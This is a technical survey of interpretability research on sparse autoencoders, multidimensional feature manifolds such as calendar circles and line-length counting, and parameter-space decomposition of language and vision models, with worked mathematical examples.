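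Adding latents with a close counterpart usually increased the error, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice. Leask and colleagues avoided this by replacing the counterparts with them. By adding novel latents and swapping the others, they could convert the dictionary of 768 latents step by step into one of 12,288. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete as well as coarse. The cutoff between the two kinds of latent is only a rule of thumb, and they had to lower it to 0.4 for dictionaries trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

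Another way to test completeness is to examine what a dictionary fails to rebuild. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. If a dictionary merely lacks some features, its error should be easy to predict from the activations. Suppose a network represents two features as perpendicular directions and the dictionary has only the first. The activations (3, 4) then leave an error of (0, 4), and (1, 2) leaves (0, 2). Keeping the second element and dropping the first gives the right error every time, and this rule is linear. Engels and colleagues therefore fitted the best linear rule, a table $B$, and split the error into two parts:

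$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + r$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt vector and $r$ is the nonlinear error, which the rule can't predict. The rule explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variation in the error, depending on the dictionary.

In the middle layers, larger dictionaries with the same number of active latents had a smaller total error, but the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant, though it shrank somewhat in other layers. A slower search for the best activations barely reduced the nonlinear part, so the simple encoder wasn't the main cause. Engels and colleagues trained a separate new dictionary on each part of the error. The one for the nonlinear part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear part, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret.

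"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" concludes that the nonlinear part of the reconstruction error probably contains few features that a larger dictionary could learn. If so, no dictionary of this kind will be complete, however large. But the differences between the linear and nonlinear parts are modest, and the claim about very large dictionaries extrapolates from the smaller ones tested. Leaving out the nonlinear part also worsens the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest, so it isn't harmless noise.

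A dictionary might also miss features that it could represent in principle, because they are too rare. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah wrote that a dictionary with 13 million features had some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, while Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. He guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, so a complete dictionary would need at least a hundred times as many features. Features below some frequency may be effectively impossible to find without far more efficient methods, and he thought they might be the vast majority of all features.

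The estimate assumes that each coffee shop has its own feature. A model could instead represent each shop as a combination of "coffee shop", a street and a name, which would take far fewer features. The number of missing features therefore depends on which features are atomic.

### Atomicity

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents break down into simpler parts by training a second autoencoder on the latents of the first. This "meta-autoencoder" reconstructed the directions of 49,152 GPT-2 latents rather than activation vectors, using about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents" for each direction.

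The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words beginning with a capital E. Leask and colleagues tested 1,000 latents. For each one, they gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of its meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, which suggests that latents in the large dictionary are compounds of latents in a small one.

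The breakdowns are incomplete, because the meta-latents explain only 55 percent of the variance in the directions. Nothing in Einstein's list distinguishes him from other famous German scientists whose names begin with E, so the unexplained part may contain whatever is specific to him. The model may also have an atomic Einstein feature and activate "scientist" and "Germany" alongside it. A latent that covers all three would then point partly along each. In that case the network has an atomic unit that the dictionary failed to isolate, but the latent is still a compound.

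The pressure to use few latents can also cause feature absorption, in which a latent that seems clear fails to activate on some inputs that fit its apparent meaning. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Since "lion" starts with L, training can add the L direction to the "lion" latent and leave the general one off for that word. The rebuilt vector is just as accurate, with one active latent instead of two. But the general latent now responds to words that start with L except "lion", and a person who reads only the examples that activate it won't notice the exception.

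*A is for Absorption* (2024) tested for absorption using the first letters of words in Gemma Scope, a published collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models. It fitted probes limited to a few latents. For the letter L, a two-latent probe did much better than a one-latent probe, which indicates that the feature had split, while for N the second latent made little difference. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. Enlarging a dictionary or reducing its number of active latents can therefore make its general latents less reliable, even though these changes seem to improve it.

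In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) call a latent an "atomic interpretable unit" if it can serve as a basic term in an explanation. Starting from what an explanation needs, they derive five requirements for a dictionary of such units. Each latent should stand for one concept, no two latents should stand for the same concept, and the dictionary should cover every concept. Every latent should be used, but only a few should be active at once.

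They evaluated more than 600 autoencoders and paid particular attention to latents that account for a large share of the total activation. The share of latent $i$ on input $x$ is

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_j f_j(x)}$$

A latent's dominance is its share of the total activation on an input, averaged over many inputs. If three latents have activations of 6, 3 and 1, the first has a share of 0.6. A language model wrote a description of each sampled latent, and a judge model used the description to rank three new passages by how strongly they activate the latent. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. The judge was right 61.8 percent of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1 percent for the rest. This gap is small, and two of the seven types of autoencoder didn't show it, but it means the descriptions worked less well for the latents that have the most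 influence on any explanation built from a dictionary.

Dominant latents also had more near-duplicates. In one dictionary for Pythia-160M, a small open model, one latent responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times in a sample, but only seven times together. Yet their directions had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either one raised the model's score for the same next word, "aim", on most of the prompts tested. In what Zhang and Wang call sharding, the dictionary splits what looks like a single effect on the model by context, so each latent mixes the effect with the context in which it appears.

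### Uniqueness

An autoencoder's weights start as random numbers, and the choice of numbers shouldn't matter if training finds the network's own units. For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained dictionaries on the same text in the same order and changed only the starting weights. They paired the latents of two dictionaries twice, once by encoder weights, which determine when a latent is active, and once by direction, each time making the average similarity as high as possible. A pair counted as shared if it appeared in both pairings with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

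Two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents for one MLP layer of Pythia 160M shared 42 percent of their latents, while two of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent. Adding more runs raised the share of latents with a match slowly. Among nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Many unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest latent in the other run responded to characters inside longer words. A single run therefore misses features that people would recognise. Longer training increased the overlap between runs, but larger dictionaries reduced it, contrary to the conjecture.

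Overlap also depends on the type of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an L1 penalty than with a fixed number of active latents. Leask and colleagues used a sparsity penalty and found close counterparts for 94 percent of the latents across GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size, though they compared only directions.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied what kind of latent fails to reappear when a dictionary is retrained. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents each on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent's direction reappeared in the other dictionaries. The average was about 75 percent. Most latents reappeared nearly every time, a smaller group almost never did, and few were in between.

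Removing some of the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents were also active less often and tended to respond to superficial patterns. Automatic descriptions mentioned a substring, such as a fragment of a word, for 39 percent of them, compared with 11 percent of the stable ones.

As a group, the unstable latents still occupied largely the same dimensions in every run, and fewer dimensions than the stable ones. Two dictionaries can span the same plane with different pairs of directions, so comparing latents one at a time would understate how similar the dictionaries are.

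Changing the method can also make latents more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. They also describe other researchers' methods, such as tying latents to typical examples in the data or training on text generated by the model itself.

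Stability alone doesn't show that latents belong to the network, because a method could make the same arbitrary choice every time. Paulo and Belrose learned that every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same random initialisation, and suspected that this had helped other researchers match latents between neighbouring layers.

Latents might also recur because they reflect regularities in text rather than anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared dictionaries for the trained models with dictionaries for versions with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each dictionary, then used each description to judge whether the marked tokens in new examples activated that latent.

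In many settings, the scores for random and trained models were similar, especially for the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. A short calculation shows how random weights might preserve enough structure. If token vectors are sparse sums of features, $x = Dz$, then multiplying by a random table $W$ gives

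$$Wx = (WD)z$$

This is still a sparse sum of the same features, in new directions. Heap and colleagues leave open whether this or another mechanism explains their result.

One clear difference was that latents from the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while latents from the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Bricken and colleagues had found latents similar to the random models' when they shuffled a model's weights. Latents from trained models may therefore still be meaningful, but a high average score doesn't establish that they are.

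### What latents miss and what they change

Examples that activate a latent can't show what fails to activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new passages resembling each latent's examples and counted how many activated the latent. They applied this test to a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with very high interpretability scores, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

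Poor passages did not cause these failures. People who didn't know where a passage came from rated 79 percent of the passages that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of those that did activate it.

Serious gaps affected only about 6 percent of these latents, but the test excluded rare latents and those that didn't respond reliably to shortened versions of their own examples, which left only 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, as one would expect if absorption creates more exceptions in larger dictionaries.

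Two latents with the same apparent meaning can also have different effects. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two latents that seemed to mean "green". Both were active on the same token and on similar examples, and both directly promoted words related to green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

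The second latent had strong connections to later latents for hexadecimal colour codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, suppressing this latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. The model therefore used the two latents for different purposes, which their examples had not revealed.

The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar latents. Only one latent in each group changed the model's answer, and Claude had to rank the latents by how likely they were to be that one. A score of 0 means that Claude always ranked the right latent first, and random ranking would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457, barely better than guessing, when it saw only the examples that activate each latent, which is the usual way of describing latents. It scored 0.381 when it also had information about later latents. Both scores come from a small sample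 of ten groups.

Leask and colleagues emphasise that latents can be useful without being canonical. They tested their GPT-2 dictionaries on eight text-classification datasets, with tasks such as predicting the sentiment of Amazon reviews from the single best latent. The effect of dictionary size varied between datasets. They also removed the latents for one concept and checked whether other concepts stayed intact. Larger dictionaries generally did worse on this test. These results make it harder to argue that larger dictionaries are better because they come closer to a correct list.

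### When true features can be recovered

Identifiability theory studies when observations are enough to determine their hidden causes. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, apply it to neural networks, and a version of their argument appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. They assume that data arise from hidden variables $z$, such as whether a picture contains an elephant. A function $g$ turns the variables into a picture, and the network $f$ turns the picture into activations $y$. Under further assumptions, training the network to classify makes the combined result linear:

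$$y = f(g(z)) = Az$$

The activations then contain the hidden variables, but the table $A$ mixes them. Sparse coding can undo the mixing if few variables are active at once and $A$ meets certain conditions. For example, take three directions $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. They add up to zero, so $2d_2$ is the same vector as $d_1 + 3d_2 + d_3$. If we assume sparsity, we choose the first description because it uses one direction instead of three.

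Klindt and colleagues looked for evidence of linearity by comparing the activations for a picture of an elephant with a pink ball to the sum of the activations for each object alone. The two were similar, as they were in further examples. This supports the linearity assumption for pictures of a few objects, but the proof also requires that the combined function is invertible, that every hidden variable matters for the task, and that training has found the best possible solution. Klindt and colleagues also acknowledge that it is controversial to assume that data come from a definite set of hidden variables.

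Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take it as given that the activations are sparse sums of features, and ask what a dictionary will learn from them. If no two feature directions overlap by more than a small amount $\epsilon$ and there are enough latents, a dictionary made of the true directions has an error of order $\epsilon^2$. If the features are so rare that two are almost never active together, a dictionary is close to optimal exactly when it rebuilds each feature perfectly on its own. For an autoencoder with encoder $E$, decoder $D$ and nonlinear function $\sigma$, this means that every feature direction $w_j$ satisfies

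$$w_j = D\,\sigma(E\,w_j)$$

With ReLU and no sparsity penalty, however, a dictionary can reconstruct its input perfectly without finding any features. Because $x = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$, it needs only two latents for each element of the vector, one for positive values and one for negative values. These latents are just the original axes, so recovering the features depends on sparsity as well as good reconstruction.

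Tang and colleagues also prove that training can get stuck. Suppose an autoencoder has two latents for two features, and only one latent may be active at a time. If the first latent responds more strongly than the second to both features, the second is never active, and the first learns a weighted average of the two features' directions. Small adjustments to the weights can't fix this. Paulo and Belrose likewise attribute the differences between their runs to the many imperfect solutions training can end in.

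Several assumptions behind these theories remain unverified for real language models. Tang and colleagues concede that activations may not be sums of nearly perpendicular features, and the nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues found is a reason to doubt that they are. The main results of Tang and colleagues also assume that at most one feature is active at a time, while dictionaries for language models typically have dozens of active latents on each token. The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues requires the network to use features in every combination, but some combinations never occur, since the word "lion" always starts with "l".

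Both theories also represent each feature by a single number and a single direction. If a feature occupied a plane instead, many pairs of directions would describe it equally well, and nothing would make separate training runs learn the same pair.

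## Features that need more than one dimension, 2024 to 2026

Any two distinct directions span a plane, so a plane in activation space may simply contain two separate one-dimensional features. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for single features that need a whole plane. Such a feature would contradict the usual assumption of the linear representation hypothesis that each feature has a single direction.

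### When a feature can't be split

Engels and colleagues treat a feature as a rule that assigns a vector to every input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if one can rotate and shift the coordinates so that the vector separates into two parts, *a* and *b*, in either of these ways:

- The parts are independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place name.
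- The parts never occur together, as with breeds of dog if each breed has its own axis.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it. Points spread evenly around a unit circle are an example. Their two coordinates aren't independent, because a horizontal position of 1 forces the vertical position to be 0. Both coordinates are also nonzero at nearly every point. Rotating the axes doesn't change either fact, because a circle looks the same after any rotation.

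Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues measure how reducible a feature is. They calculate how much information one coordinate gives about the other under the rotation most favourable to reducibility, and what share of the points fits into a narrow strip. Both measures depend only on which vectors occur and how often, not on what the network does with them.

### Seven days on a circle

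Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for such features. Two latents can span a plane, but both would then be active on almost every input, which the sparsity penalty discourages. A dictionary is therefore likely to learn many latents pointing in different directions within the plane. They grouped latents with similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, they found groups in which the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century lay around a circle in the right order. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

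The researchers first noticed the three GPT-2 circles by eye. When they later ranked 1,000 groups by the two measures combined, the circles came 9th, 28th and 15th. They found few other interpretable examples, and didn't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

A circle is a convenient shape for calendar arithmetic. Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and place day *k* at an angle of *k* × 360/7 degrees, so that neighbours are about 51 degrees apart. Monday is at (1, 0) and Friday is at (−0.90, −0.43). Adding three days is a rotation by about 154 degrees, which takes Friday to Monday:

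$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.90 & -0.43 \\ 0.43 & -0.90 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -0.90 \\ -0.43 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The same four weights work for every starting day, and passing from Sunday to Monday needs no special rule.

If a dictionary has one latent for each day and an analyst treats the seven latents as separate units, "three days later" becomes seven unrelated links, such as Monday to Thursday and Tuesday to Friday. The seven possible shifts need 49 links. Only the overlaps between the latents' directions reflect the order of the days. They are 0.62 for neighbouring days, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart. An analyst who expects separate features could mistake these overlaps for interference caused by superposition. The dictionary also has no latent for a time such as late Monday evening.

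### What language models do with the circle

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 similar questions about months, Mistral got 125 right and Llama got 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly, so having the circles isn't enough to do the arithmetic.

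The researchers then intervened on the residual stream at the word for the day or month. They fitted a circle there, moved the model's position on the circle to another day's position, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day. Two dimensions therefore carried nearly all the information about the day that later layers used.

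*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds days and months by ordinary addition rather than by rotating the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

They showed this by copying part of the model's activations between prompts. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model output "February". Copying from the question about August into an addition problem tended to make it output 14. Across all such tests, the model gave the predicted sum more than 60 percent of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. If the model had used a rotation, 14 months would have been indistinguishable from 2. The model's mistakes are also evidence against a rotation, because most of them involved passing the end of the cycle, which is no harder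 for a rotation than any other step.

The sum itself also takes up more than one dimension. Feucht and colleagues found it on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. For example, 4 and 14 are at the same angle on the circle with period 10, and all even numbers are at the same angle on the circle with period 2. Within one layer, addition depends mostly on 28 neurons. Removing them cut accuracy from 95 to 24 percent, whereas removing all the other neurons in that layer cut it only to 86 percent.

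Engels and colleagues described the calendar circles as the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, later layers apparently get the month mentioned in the question from the calendar circle, and the model does the arithmetic with other circles. This result covers one model and only questions that count forward, so another model might still do the arithmetic by rotating along the calendar circle.

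### A new meaning for "linear"

The weekday circle seems to contradict the linear representation hypothesis, but in Anthropic's July 2024 update Olah argued that the hypothesis had combined two claims. One was that features are one-dimensional. The other was that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which he thought mattered much more. He proposed to call a representation linear if it has two properties:

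- Composition as addition: the layer represents several features at once by adding their vectors.
- Intensity as scaling: a feature that is twice as strong contributes a vector twice as long.

A feature can have both properties and still occupy a plane. If *m* is the point for Tuesday on the circle, Tuesday at strength *s* contributes *s* × *m*. All the points move towards zero as the strength falls, so the full shape is a cone, and the meaning can change only if the angle changes. Engels and colleagues had seen roughly this shape. The largest variation in their groups was usually in intensity, and the circle appeared in the next two dimensions.

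Most existing methods still work if features can have more than one dimension. A probe for Tuesday still finds a direction, because Tuesday is a fixed point on the shape that represents the days of the week. Researchers can still add that direction to the residual stream to change the model's output, and the Othello results still count as evidence for linearity. Olah thought that if addition or scaling had failed, researchers would have to reconsider even how to interpret weights.

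In 2020, Claim 1 equated features with directions. Under the new definition, directions are no longer the basic units, because a feature can be a whole family of them. A circle, for example, contains infinitely many directions, one for each angle, and the definition gives no reason to prefer the seven that correspond to days of the week. Olah was not at all confident that this definition would last either.

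He also suspected that such shapes would be more complicated than necessary. Neighbouring points on a smooth curve have nearly parallel vectors, which are hard to tell apart, so a network might bend the curve through extra dimensions to separate them.

### Counting the characters in a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found a curve of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their paper, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published in October 2025, examines how the model places line breaks in text of a fixed width. A manifold is a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface, and the points on a feature manifold stand for the values of a feature. To break a line correctly, the model has to track how many characters the line already contains, though its input consists of tokens rather than characters.

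The average residual stream vectors for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of their variance. Ten latents covered the same curve, each active over a range of counts that overlapped its neighbours' ranges. The vectors rebuilt from these latents followed the curve closely, with slight kinks.

A probe along a single direction also explained 98.5 percent of the variance in the count, but that doesn't show that the count is one-dimensional. Gurnee and colleagues tested the curve by removing its six dimensions, which substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the position on the curve with the position for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

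They gave two reasons why one dimension would not be enough. One is resolution: 150 distinguishable points along one direction need either very long vectors or very small gaps. The other is that the model has to compare the count with the line's width, which it does in attention heads. If the count *i* and the width *w* were single numbers, a head's score would be a multiple of *i* × *w*, which keeps growing and has no peak where the two are close. On a circle, with the count at angle $\theta_i$ and the width at $\theta_w$, a head that rotates one of them by $\delta$ computes

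$$\text{score} = \cos(\theta_w - \theta_i - \delta)$$

The model represents character count and line width as curves more complex than circles. Certain attention heads twist one curve to line up with the other at an offset, so the match is closest when the count is a set distance short of the width. The highest cosine similarity between the two sets of vectors is only about 0.25 in the residual stream, but about 1 inside such a head. Several heads use different offsets, which together give a precise estimate of how many characters remain.

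Here the model does use a rotation, and the same rotation works for every line width. Gurnee and colleagues consider the ten latents and the curve to be two valid descriptions of one object. They found that object through the latents, but describing the computation with latents alone adds what they call a "complexity tax" of many small pieces and interactions. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found latents with similar overlapping ranges in open models, and the automatic labels for these latents often missed their role in counting.

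### How sparse autoencoders divide a curve

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the company Goodfire, examines how well latents represent such shapes in general. It distinguishes three possibilities. A dictionary captures a shape if a few latents span its dimensions and the same few are active at every point. It shatters the shape if each latent covers a separate region. Dilution is the intermediate case, in which many latents overlap and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

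Five kinds of autoencoder trained on Llama 3.1 8B showed dilution, needing many more latents to rebuild a shape than the shape has dimensions. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, becoming active every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

This makes the latents hard to interpret one at a time. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a curve that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The latents that reconstruct it have labels such as words beginning with "Hor", statistical correlation, and "Petitioner" in legal opinions, none of them about rhyme. Latent labels fit some other curves better. In Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, one latent on a temperature curve has a label about cold weather, and another has a label about extreme heat.

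One can try to reassemble a shape by grouping its latents, as Engels and colleagues did. Latents on distant parts of a curve needn't have similar directions, so grouping them by direction may not work. Bhalla and colleagues tested five ways to group latents for colours, days and temperature, using only three latents for each shape. Similarity of direction failed to separate the three sets, but measures of which latents tend to be active or inactive together succeeded. They call this kind of regrouping a workaround, because latents that contribute to several shapes blur the groups.

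### Blocks instead of single directions

*Structuring Sparsity* builds the shapes into the dictionary from the start. A block-sparse featurizer replaces each latent with a block of *b* directions that are active or inactive together:

$$x \approx \sum_{g} z_g D_g \qquad \text{with few blocks active}$$

Here $D_g$ holds the directions of block *g*, and $z_g$ is a list of *b* numbers. The norm of $z_g$ shows how strongly the feature is present, and its direction shows where on the shape the input lies. When *b* is 2, for example, (3, 4) and (5, 0) have the same strength, 5, but different positions. The numbers are allowed to be negative because applying a ReLU to them would confine each block to part of its subspace. An ordinary sparse autoencoder is roughly the case where *b* is 1.

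In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun first used artificial data made by adding points from known circles, spheres and other shapes. The matching block explained between 93 and 97 percent of the variance in a shape's contribution, close to the best possible 99 percent. An ordinary autoencoder explained about 53 percent, even though it could use as many of its best directions as a block contains. The data fitted the blocks' assumptions exactly, so the result shows that the method works when those assumptions hold.

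The true shapes of the features in DINOv3, a real image model, are unknown, so the comparison used the number of bits needed to record an activation to a fixed accuracy, including bits for the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Blocks need fewer bits to identify which units are active. Picking 2 of 8 blocks takes about 5 bits, while picking 6 of 24 single directions takes about 17. With one version of the method, blocks needed fewer bits than single directions at every dictionary width and number of active units tested, and blocks of two to four directions needed the fewest. With a less constrained version, the best block size was between one and three directions, so the advantage was smaller. When blocks could use up to 16 dimensions, they used about three on average.

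The method also gave a new view of InceptionV1's curve detectors by finding a single block that responded to curves at every angle. As the researchers rotated a drawn curve through 360 degrees, 59 percent of the variation in the block completed one cycle, and another 18 percent repeated every 180 degrees. The block offers an explanation for why the responses of some neuron families in the network also repeat every 180 degrees.

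These results come from vision models, where continuous variation in angle, position and lighting is common. The researchers suspect that blocks don't suit language directly, and they don't propose blocks as a universal unit.

### One curve or many directions

Olah conceded that any multidimensional feature can probably be described as a collection of one-dimensional ones, as the ten counting latents illustrate. He suggested that continuity could be a reason to prefer describing it as one multidimensional feature, for example if the model placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues tested phrases such as "very late on Monday" in Mistral 7B. The vectors for late Monday lay closer to Tuesday, and those for early Monday lay closer to Sunday.

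However, separate latents could produce almost the same result. Half of the Monday vector plus half of the Tuesday vector points midway between them, and the sum's length is 90 percent of the circle's radius. Only precise measurements could distinguish a circle from a seven-sided figure.

Interventions can show whether intermediate activations matter to later layers. When Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. Goodfire's researchers also trained a small model to predict images of a car in a valley. Moving its activations along the curve for the car's position moved the car smoothly across the image, while moving them in a straight line produced garbled images and sudden jumps. A single steering direction would therefore have described position poorly, though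 many local directions might have worked.

The choice between describing a feature as one shape or as a list of latents matters most when a single operation acts on the whole shape. The line-breaking heads apply the same rotation at every count, so a list of latents has to repeat that fact many times. Llama's calendar arithmetic doesn't rotate the circle of months, so separate latents for the seven days or twelve months might lose little. A network's weights determine whether it has such a shared operation, which is one reason some researchers have begun to look for units in the weights themselves.

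## Mechanisms in the weights as units, 2025 and 2026

Dictionary latents, blocks and curves all describe activations, which are the results of a network's computation. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed dividing up the weights that do the computing. They call the resulting units mechanisms and think of them as steps in the network's algorithm rather than representations of properties of the input.

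A network's weights together define a point in parameter space, which has one axis for each weight. A mechanism is a vector in this space, so it can include weights from any number of neurons, attention heads and layers. If a model has learned that the sky is blue, Braun and colleagues expect a single vector to implement this fact, even if the weights involved lie in several layers. Changing the weights along this vector should change the output on text where the model uses the fact, while removing the vector should make no difference on other text.

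### The case against units found in activations

A transcoder usually has far more units than the MLP layer it replaces, and often a different nonlinear function, so it can carry out computations that the original layer could not. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that this makes latents a poor guide to the weights. Someone who knows which latents are active still doesn't know which weights to edit to make a precise change to the model's behaviour, and can't easily predict how the model will behave on text unlike the text the researchers studied.

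These methods also set no limit on the number of units. Braun and colleagues imagine a layer that only multiplies its input by one table of weights. A transcoder can keep splitting this layer into narrower latents. If the units must instead add up to the table itself, extra units bring no benefit, and the whole table is a single mechanism.

Latents also don't explain why their directions lie where they do. The Einstein latent in GPT-2, for example, points partly along directions for science and Germany. Braun and colleagues think this is because the network applies the same physics-related mechanisms to Einstein as to other topics in physics. If so, the mechanisms would explain where the directions lie, but Braun and colleagues did not test this on a language model.

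They also suggest defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism, so that features are defined by computation rather than the reverse. "Cat or car" is then a feature only if the network has a mechanism dedicated to it. The definition doesn't require anyone to understand the property, and it doesn't refer to an imaginary larger network. But "mechanism" becomes the difficult term to define, so the definition helps only if researchers can identify mechanisms without making equally arbitrary choices.

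### Four requirements on a part of the weights

To find a better division than a list of every neuron's weights, researchers train parts of the weights, called parameter components, to meet four requirements:

1. The components add up to the network's weights.
2. On any input, the network needs as few components as possible to produce its output.
3. One can remove the components that an input doesn't need in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output.
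4. Each component is as simple as possible.

The simplest component is a table of the form $uv^\top$, in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* is $u_i v_j$. Such a table has rank one. If a weight table $W$ is a sum of rank-one parts, its effect on an input $x$ is

$$Wx = \sum_c u_c\,(v_c \cdot x)$$

Each part reads the input along $v_c$ and writes the result along $u_c$. If $v_c$ is at right angles to $x$, the part reads 0 and writes nothing, so removing it changes nothing. For example, one can divide a table that doubles its input like this:

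$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

On the input (3, 3), the part that reads along (1, 1) gets 6 and writes (6, 6), which is the whole output, while the other part reads 0. If the table were divided along its axes instead, (3, 3) would need both parts, one to write (6, 0) and one to write (0, 6). The weights alone give no reason to prefer the diagonal division, but it is better if the inputs always lie along the diagonals, because each input then needs only one part.

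A part can also be unnecessary because the ReLU neurons it feeds stay at 0 with or without it.

The requirement about combinations prevents needed parts from being counted as unnecessary. Suppose one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either alone changes the output by 5, so both count as needed.

### Recovering known mechanisms in toy networks

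Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which trains a set of components to add up to a network's original weights. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output, then runs the network with only the most influential ones. Training adjusts the components so that this reduced network reproduces the original output. A further penalty favours components of low rank, which are sums of only a few rank-one matrices.

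Braun and colleagues tested the method on networks small enough that they could work out the expected mechanisms in advance. One of these, the pentagon model, has a weight table with two rows and five columns, one column for each feature. Only the columns for active features affect the output, so each column is a natural candidate for a mechanism. The method found five components that pointed almost exactly along these columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11 percent too short. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split up a table, could have found at most two. The method needed some adjustment to get the right answer, and training in this small setting was brittle.

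Another network had to compute $x + \text{ReLU}(x)$ for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so individual neurons had to handle several inputs. The method found a component for each input, which used largely the same neurons as the original network used for that input. Removing half of the components raised the error only slightly if the components for the active inputs were kept, and much more if they were removed. In a version with the 50 neurons split between two layers, the components spanned both layers, but more of them combined the computations for two inputs than in the single-layer version.

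The method was impractical for larger networks. Each component was as large as the whole network, so splitting a million weights into 1,000 components would take a billion numbers. Researchers also had to choose the number of active components in advance, and gradient-based estimates of the effect of removing a component can be wrong.

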